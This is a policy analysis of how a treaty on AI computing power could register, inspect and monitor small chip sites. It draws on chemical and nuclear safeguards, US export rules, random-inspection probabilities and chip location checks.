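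Because the threshold for inspection is higher than the threshold for declaration, only 229 of the 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites were open to routine inspection at the end of 2024, according to OPCW (2025). Inspectors know where the other sites are and what they make without routinely visiting them. The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to a plant's output in any of the previous three years, so a plant can't escape inspection by producing less for one year.

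Plants that make unlisted chemicals are the closest match for small data centers. There are thousands of them, nearly all do harmless work, and their equipment could serve another purpose. Each plant's declaration is short, giving the owner's name, the address, the main activities, the number of production units and a rough range for annual output.

Inspectors choose among these plants at random, with weights that favour an even spread across regions and take account of what each plant does. The host government gets at least 120 hours' notice, and a visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. In 2024 inspectors visited 137 of the 4,441 plants open to inspection, or 3%. At that rate, the average plant would be visited about once every 32 years.

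Those visits turned up many clerical errors. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no uncertainties in its 200 industry inspections, but after 108 of them it recommended adding information to the declarations. Errors in the forms also sent inspectors to three plants that were not subject to inspection. Trade records were worse, with discrepancies in 567 of the 807 declared international transfers large enough to need matching declarations. A chip ledger would also depend on buyers and sellers reporting the same transaction, so it should have staff to resolve mismatches. Mismatches should be less common than in chemical trade records, because a serial number leaves less room for disagreement than a tonnage.

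Governments still report national totals that include amounts below the declaration thresholds. Britain collects the figures from every organisation that handles Schedule 2 chemicals or makes or trades Schedule 3 chemicals, however small the amount. The UK government says 253 organisations reported on this basis in 2025, compared with 66 that declared large-scale production of organic chemicals. The OPCW receives only the totals, so it learns how much material the small holders have but not who they are.

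It would be a mistake to copy the treaty's cap on inspections per country. Under Schedule 3 and the rules for unlisted chemicals, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its number of declared plants, or 20 if that is lower. A country with 1,000 declared plants therefore receives at most 20 a year. A similar cap on chip inspections would protect large countries most, which are the ones with enough chips to hide a serious project.

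The chemical rules show that an inspectorate can keep a list of several thousand ordinary sites and visit a few at random. They are weaker evidence that this approach works against a government that cheats. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, but inspectors could never confirm that its declaration was complete, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Chips are also easier to move than a chemical plant, so five days' notice would give an owner time to borrow accelerators to fill the gaps in a rack.

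### Small amounts of nuclear material

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets a government ask to exempt some nuclear material, up to a national total of one kilogram of plutonium or its equivalent in enriched uranium, plus ten tonnes of natural uranium. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Exemption from IAEA safeguards* lists the kinds of material that qualify in the United States, such as a few grams inside a measuring instrument or material for non-nuclear uses.

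This limit applies to the whole country, whereas most proposed chip thresholds apply to a site. A government can't get a larger exemption by dividing its plutonium among more laboratories. One kilogram is an eighth of the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If drafters fear a project with 10,000 H100s, the same proportion would exempt 1,250 H100s per country. The hypothetical state from the previous section has 20,000 H100-equivalents in its smallest sites alone, which is 16 times that limit.

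Nuclear rules also add up medium-sized stocks. Under the Holy See's additional protocol, which follows a standard text, a government reports each location with more than ten tonnes of unprocessed uranium. It also adds up the stocks at locations with between one and ten tonnes, and reports the total if it exceeds ten tonnes. It would therefore report six stores of two tonnes each as a total of 12 tonnes. A chip treaty could do the same for chips in rooms too small to declare separately.

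The small quantities protocol, an arrangement for countries with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility, is the best warning against full exemption. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, it suspends most of the usual checks. Under the original version, a government didn't have to send an opening inventory, and inspectors had no right to make routine visits. The IAEA therefore had to take the government's word that it qualified.

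In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness in the safeguards system. The revised version requires an opening inventory and early notice of any plan to build a nuclear facility, and it allows inspections. But the board couldn't impose it on countries that already had the original. Saudi Arabia kept the original until 2024, even while building its first research reactor. The IAEA reports that Cyprus, Zambia and three other countries switched to the revised version between July 2024 and June 2025. At the end of 2024, 15 countries still had the original, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about whether they are complying.

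A chip treaty that fully exempted small sites would repeat the nuclear system's original mistake, because nobody could check whether an exempt site was really small. The mistake would also be hard to correct, since every government that benefited from the exemption would have to agree to give it up. The nuclear system had some protection against the worst consequences because a country with a few grams of uranium needs years and a large plant to make a weapon. By contrast, 16 H100s can run a capable model on the day they arrive.

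### Registration and a yearly line

The lightest duty is registration without inspection. The owner reports the site's address, a contact, the chips' serial numbers and any fast links to other sites. If an official takes an hour to check each form, checking all 6,120 sites in the hypothetical state would take about 765 person-days, or a year's work for three or four people. Inspecting the sites in the two smallest size groups once a year would take 8,000 person-days.

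Owners can defeat registration by lying on the form. An owner with 40 chips at a site can register 60 and keep the other 20 hidden elsewhere, and a government can order its hospitals to register servers they don't have. But whoever files a false entry has to give serial numbers for the missing chips, 20 in the first example, and if inspectors find any of those chips at another site, they have evidence of a lie. Under a full exemption, finding the same chips would prove nothing, because no one would have had to declare where they were.

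A register also goes out of date as firms move, merge and replace equipment. To keep it current, owners can file a one-line declaration each year that confirms the address and number of chips or lists what has changed. This should take a few minutes if nothing has changed. Some owners will forget. Even among governments, only 76 of the 102 that reported on their past chemical activities in 2024 met the deadline. An owner who doesn't file should first get a reminder and, if they ignore it, a visit.

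A small site should declare its exact number of chips. Broad ranges suit chemical plants, whose output varies, but a range of 16 to 100 chips would let an owner lose 80 without changing the declaration.

For the smallest sites, a treaty could borrow the British approach and ask only for a national total. A government office would collect the individual figures, and the inspectorate would never have the addresses of thousands of lightly guarded server rooms. A dishonest government could invent the total, but its later claims would have to be consistent with it. If it declared 20,000 chips in tiny sites and 5,000 disappeared from a large site a year later, it could not say that those 5,000 had been in server rooms all along. If it claimed they went there during the year, the inspectorate could ask for the sales records.

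### Visiting a few sites at random

Random visits give owners a reason to fill in their forms honestly. The invented state has 1,000 sites with 60 H100-equivalents each. Visiting all of them would take 3,000 person-days a year, compared with 180 for a random sample of 60.

Suppose there are *N* sites on the list, *D* of them have diverted their chips, and inspectors visit *n* different sites. The chance of reaching at least one of the *D* sites is:

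chance = 1 − (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × …, with *n* fractions multiplied together

With 50 diverting sites, the chance of visiting at least one is 1 − (950/1,000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941), or about 96%. Each fraction is the chance that the next visit goes to an honest site, given that all the earlier ones did. With five diverting sites, the chance of visiting at least one falls to about 27%.

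| Visits a year | Person-days | Chance of reaching one of 50 sites (3,000 H100s) | Chance of reaching one of 5 sites (300 H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90 | 79% | 14% |
| 60 | 180 | 96% | 27% |
| 100 | 300 | Over 99% | 41% |
| 370 | 1,110 | Almost 100% | 90% |

Random inspection is better at finding large projects, which are also the more dangerous ones. A government that wanted 10,000 H100s for a large training run would have to take control of 167 of these sites, and inspectors would need only 13 random visits for a 90% chance of reaching one of them. Five sites have 300 chips between them, enough to run many copies of an existing model but too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. If a project used five sites for five years and inspectors drew a new sample each year, the chance of reaching one would rise to about 79%, but a project that finished in four months might never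 be inspected.

The formula assumes that a visit always reveals the diversion and that every site is on the list. The first assumption is reasonable if chips are missing, since an inspector can count the ones that remain. It is much weaker if the chips are in place but doing forbidden work, because a rack looks the same whatever it computes. If a visit to a site with a diversion exposes it only half the time, the 96% falls to just under 80% and the 27% to 14%.

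Inspectors also have to guard against fakes. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro. The men allegedly shipped real servers to China and set out non-working replicas for inspectors, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching on the equipment, examining the stickers and checking the credentials of everyone present.

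The second assumption matters more. If a government puts its secret chips in rooms it never registered, random visits have no chance of reaching them, however many inspectors it admits. Inspectors therefore also need sales records, so that any chips sent to unregistered rooms leave a gap in the records.

Three person-days per visit may also be too low an estimate. OPCW inspectors spent 1,141 days on their 137 visits to ordinary plants in 2024, more than eight days each. At that rate, 60 visits would take about 500 person-days, a sixth of the 3,000 needed for a full round at three days each. With a cap of 20 visits, like the one in the chemical treaty, the chance of visiting at least one diverting site would fall to 65% if 50 sites were diverting and 10% if five were.

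An inspector could make some visits by video. Avellar and Grunewald describe a walkthrough in which an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor says where to turn and which server to open. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code to show that the video is live. A video visit saves the travel, which is most of the work of inspecting a room with eight servers. But AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so an inspectorate should still visit some of those sites in person afterwards, and owners should know that it will.

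### Checking chips from a distance

Some accelerators can help show where they are. In the system that Avellar and Grunewald describe, a trusted server at a known location sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server.

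Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have built a rough version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own, reportedly for its newer Blackwell chips first. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips.

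For small sites, the main weakness is imprecision. A radius of 200 kilometres can show that a chip in Singapore has not gone to Beijing, which is the sort of question export officials ask, but not whether the chip is in the registered clinic or in a barracks across town. An owner can also delay the reply to make the result less precise, and a very fast private line can make a distant chip appear closer. Chips in storage can't reply at all, and neither can those in a hospital server room kept offline for privacy. Older accelerators may lack the necessary key. A treaty would also need servers that both sides trusted, because anyone who controlled one could forge its measurements.

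The check is still worth having for sites that can support it, because it costs the owner almost nothing and would reveal a chip that had left the country or stopped responding. A failure to respond would often have an innocent cause, such as a broken server or a new firewall, so the inspectorate should begin by emailing the owner.

Avellar and Grunewald's September 2026 paper also proposes random return requests. The authority would pick serial numbers from a register, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby office, such as a US embassy or consulate. Staff there would check the chip and send it back, and the paper suggests lending the owner a spare in the meantime. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Large data centers already replace faulty chips, and a study of 1,056 Nvidia accelerators at an American supercomputing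 center found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year.

The request would burden a small site more than a large one. A firm with one server may have nobody who can safely remove an accelerator, and sending the whole machine means shipping about 130 kilograms. The receiving office also needs secure storage and staff who can spot a replica or a chip with somebody else's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the burden by starting in a few places where the risk of smuggling is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

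A treaty inspectorate should expect less from return requests than an export agency does. If a government has moved a clinic's chips to a barracks in the same country, a soldier can unplug the requested chip and send it back on time. Its return shows that the chip was probably within a day or two's travel, but not what it had been computing or for whom.

Return requests are also poor at detecting the diversion of a few chips from each of many sites. Suppose 50 sites have each diverted eight of their 60 chips. Inspectors who visit 60 sites at random have a 96% chance of reaching at least one of those 50, where a count would reveal the gap. If they instead make 60 random return requests, they have only a 33% chance of picking a missing chip, because only 400 of the 60,000 chips on the register are missing. Return requests are most useful where inspectors suspect smuggling abroad but lack the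 staff to travel.

### Visits on suspicion

Every lighter duty relies on the possibility of an eventual inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any other member, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. The OPCW reports that no member had requested one by October 2025, although inspectors had carried out 4,891 routine industry visits and still practised for short-notice inspections.

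Governments have understandable reasons not to demand inspections. An accusation damages relations and may expose how the accuser learned about the site, and a search that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and the inspectors. The right to demand an inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but there is no way to tell how much.

It would be better if most visits to small AI sites didn't depend on a government's accusation. The treaty could list events that allow the inspectorate to visit on its own initiative, such as a buyer who never confirms a purchase, two missed yearly declarations, or a serial number that appears at the wrong address. A visit would then be a routine response to a gap in the records. It would cost about as much as a random visit and be more likely to find something.

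A power to inspect small sites fails if the treaty limits it to declared ones. Undeclared sites are the most suspicious, so the inspectorate needs a right to enter them when it has evidence that they contain accelerators. Private homes would need extra protection, such as a warrant from a domestic court. A government with something to hide might refuse entry. The treaty should specify in advance how the other parties will treat a refusal, because they are unlikely to agree on this during a crisis.

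### Moving small clusters into monitored halls

Another approach is to reduce the number of small sites. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty closely related to the one by Scher and colleagues. This draft would bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Large data centers would stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them over a network. According to the notes to the draft, this would not be too burdensome, because cloud customers already work this way.

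In the invented state, the sites with 60 chips together hold 60,000 H100-equivalents. Six halls with space and power for 10,000 H100s each could hold them all. Even if a visit to each hall took 60 person-days, as for a site with 40,000 chips, the yearly total would be 360 person-days, compared with 3,000 for the scattered sites. Inspectors could also install equipment that would be far too expensive to put in a thousand server rooms. Scher and colleagues expect that checking how owners use their chips will at first require continuing physical access to them.

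The move would be expensive because someone would have to build the halls, transport about 7,500 servers and compensate owners who had just paid for cooling. Many businesses keep their own chips because they don't want confidential data to leave the premises. A factory that uses AI to stop a machine when a hand gets too close can't wait for a distant server, although a site like that rarely needs more than 16 H100s. According to the notes, some halls may not exist yet, and moving the chips could take much longer than finding the large sites.

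Consolidation also creates a risk, because sixty thousand accelerators in six halls are much easier to join together for one training run than the same chips in a thousand rooms. A government that expelled the inspectors would have six well-equipped data centers at its disposal. The notes to the draft describe this concentration as an advantage, since other countries could shut down or destroy the chips more easily. That may be true, but it relies on a far more drastic response than inspecting a small site such as a clinic.

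The method also works only for clusters that somebody has found. Because small clusters are hard to see from outside, the notes rely on domestic authorities to search sales records and interview technicians. A dishonest government could deliberately do this search badly.

Accelerators that can be securely monitored from a distance might make consolidation unnecessary, but according to the notes, the technology needs an estimated two to five more years of development. Until then, a treaty could require consolidation only for small clusters whose owners break the rules or whose sites are impossible to inspect.

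### Starting with the large sites

The same draft suggests phasing in the requirements, since a new inspectorate can't do everything in its first month. Countries would declare and centralize sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, those with more than 10,000 within another 30 days, and smaller sites later. The notes compare this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect.

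Leaving small sites until last saves work early on, when there are few inspectors and most of the computing power is in a small number of places. But governments know which sites come last. During the first stage, a country that wanted to hide 5,000 accelerators could move them from a large site that inspectors were about to see into rooms that nobody would ask about for months. The notes acknowledge this problem.

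The chemical treaty has a better sequence. Governments had to list their ordinary chemical plants within 30 days of joining, but inspections of those plants began only in the fourth year after the treaty took effect. A chip treaty could likewise require every site above the declaration threshold to register at the start and phase in only the inspections. Until inspections began, owners would have to report any sale or move in advance. The first register would contain mistakes, but it would give inspectors an inventory made before anyone knew which sites they would choose.

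### Small orders in US export rules

Export officials have had to decide how much attention to give small buyers. An old US exception lets companies export many kinds of goods without a licence if the value of each order is below a set limit. Companies may not split an order to get under the limit, and the total value they ship to one recipient in a year may not exceed twelve times that limit. The exception doesn't cover advanced AI chips.

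In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a separate exception for AI chips into its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set quotas for most countries. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, without an export licence and without using up its country's quota. The administration said most orders were below this size, especially those from universities and medical institutions. In April, Reuters reported that Trump officials were considering a lower limit of about 500 H100s. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule.

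The exception was generous by the standards of a treaty on computing power. A site with 1,700 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks. Because the limit applied per buyer and per calendar year, a company could have bought 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January. Ten companies with the same hidden owner could have bought 17,000 in a year. Avellar and Grunewald point out that buyers who want to evade export controls often hide their ownership behind shell companies or other intermediaries. This is the main objection to any allowance that depends on who the buyer is.

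The BIS rule of November 2026 applies its threshold of about 758 H100s to the size of the destination, so a supplier can't get below it by dividing an order. Buyers could still spread chips across several unlinked data centers, each below the threshold.

Neither approach produces a list of where small numbers of chips are. BIS requires data centers in a scheme for approved foreign buyers to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but Avellar and Grunewald note that its general record-keeping rules don't include inventory logs. A treaty could let small orders go ahead without permission and still record the chips' serial numbers, the address and the buyer's ultimate parent company. It should add up each parent's purchases over any twelve-month period, so that the total doesn't reset on 1 January.

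### Matching the duty to the size

The table below combines the lighter duties. The last column uses the invented state, which has no sites between 60 and 1,200 H100-equivalents. Inspectors could visit any of the sites on suspicion.

| H100-equivalents at the site | What the owner files | Routine visits | Person-days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Nothing, unless the chips work with others elsewhere | None | 0 |
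| 1 to 16 | Confirmation of each purchase that a seller registers | None | 0 |
| Over 16, up to 100 | Registration, then one line a year | 6% of sites, at random | 180 |
| Over 100, up to 1,000 | The same, with a yearly list of network links | A third of sites, at random | No such sites |
| Over 1,000, up to 10,000 | Full inventory every 90 days | Every year | 1,000 |
| Over 10,000 | Full inventory every 90 days, with cameras on site | At least every year | 1,200 |

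The total is 2,380 person-days. In the previous section, a drafter with 50 inspectors, or 2,600 person-days, had enough time to visit only the sites above 1,000 chips. With random visits, the same inspectors can also cover the sites with 60 chips and have 220 days left, enough for about 70 visits on suspicion at three days each. The plan would still work if the number of sites with 60 chips doubled, which was the change that caused the most trouble in the previous section. Inspectors could make 120 random visits instead of 60 and keep a 96% chance of reaching one of 50 diverting sites, for a total of 2,560 person-days.

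The percentages for random visits are judgment calls, and they should be higher for a country with a history of hiding chips. The row for 1 to 16 has the weakest support because it depends almost entirely on sellers.

Opponents of any exemption can object that this row still leaves too much unchecked. Sixteen H100s can run hundreds of copies of a capable model, and under the table's rules nobody would routinely check what they were doing. Better training methods will also make sites of that size more useful every year. The notes to the draft treaty allow for this, suggesting that the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. They don't propose registering every chip, partly on the expectation that few will be missing once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. That seems optimistic given the earlier estimate of up to 270,000 H100-equivalents in sites with fewer than 16.

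Opponents of exemptions can also point to Schedule 1 of the chemical treaty. Britain requires a licence from almost anyone who wants to make, keep or use those chemicals, in any amount, and issued 11 in 2025. But hardly anyone uses them, while AI servers may soon be as common in offices as photocopiers. Licensing every server would take far more officials than registering sales, and inspectors would still not know what a server was running. If the agreement must control that use too, its drafters will need a way to monitor it, which a lower threshold would not provide.

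Supporters of a high exemption can reply that even the lighter duties in the table are too much to require of people who have done nothing wrong. These duties would apply to thousands of universities, clinics and small firms, and the forms might grow longer each time a government wanted to know something new. Thieves could also use a stolen register to choose targets. The chemical inspectors' results partly support these objections, because a year of visits to industry led mostly to requests for better paperwork. If 70% of the transfers that governments report don't match, an inspectorate could spend its time correcting typing errors while a real project went ahead elsewhere.

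That last danger is serious enough to test before a treaty enters into force. Two or three governments could ask server makers to register every sale of more than one H100-equivalent for six months, then count how many buyers confirmed the sales and how many mismatches officials could resolve by telephone. If most mismatches remained unresolved, a longer register would add little. If nearly all had simple explanations, drafters would have much less reason to exempt small sites from registering.
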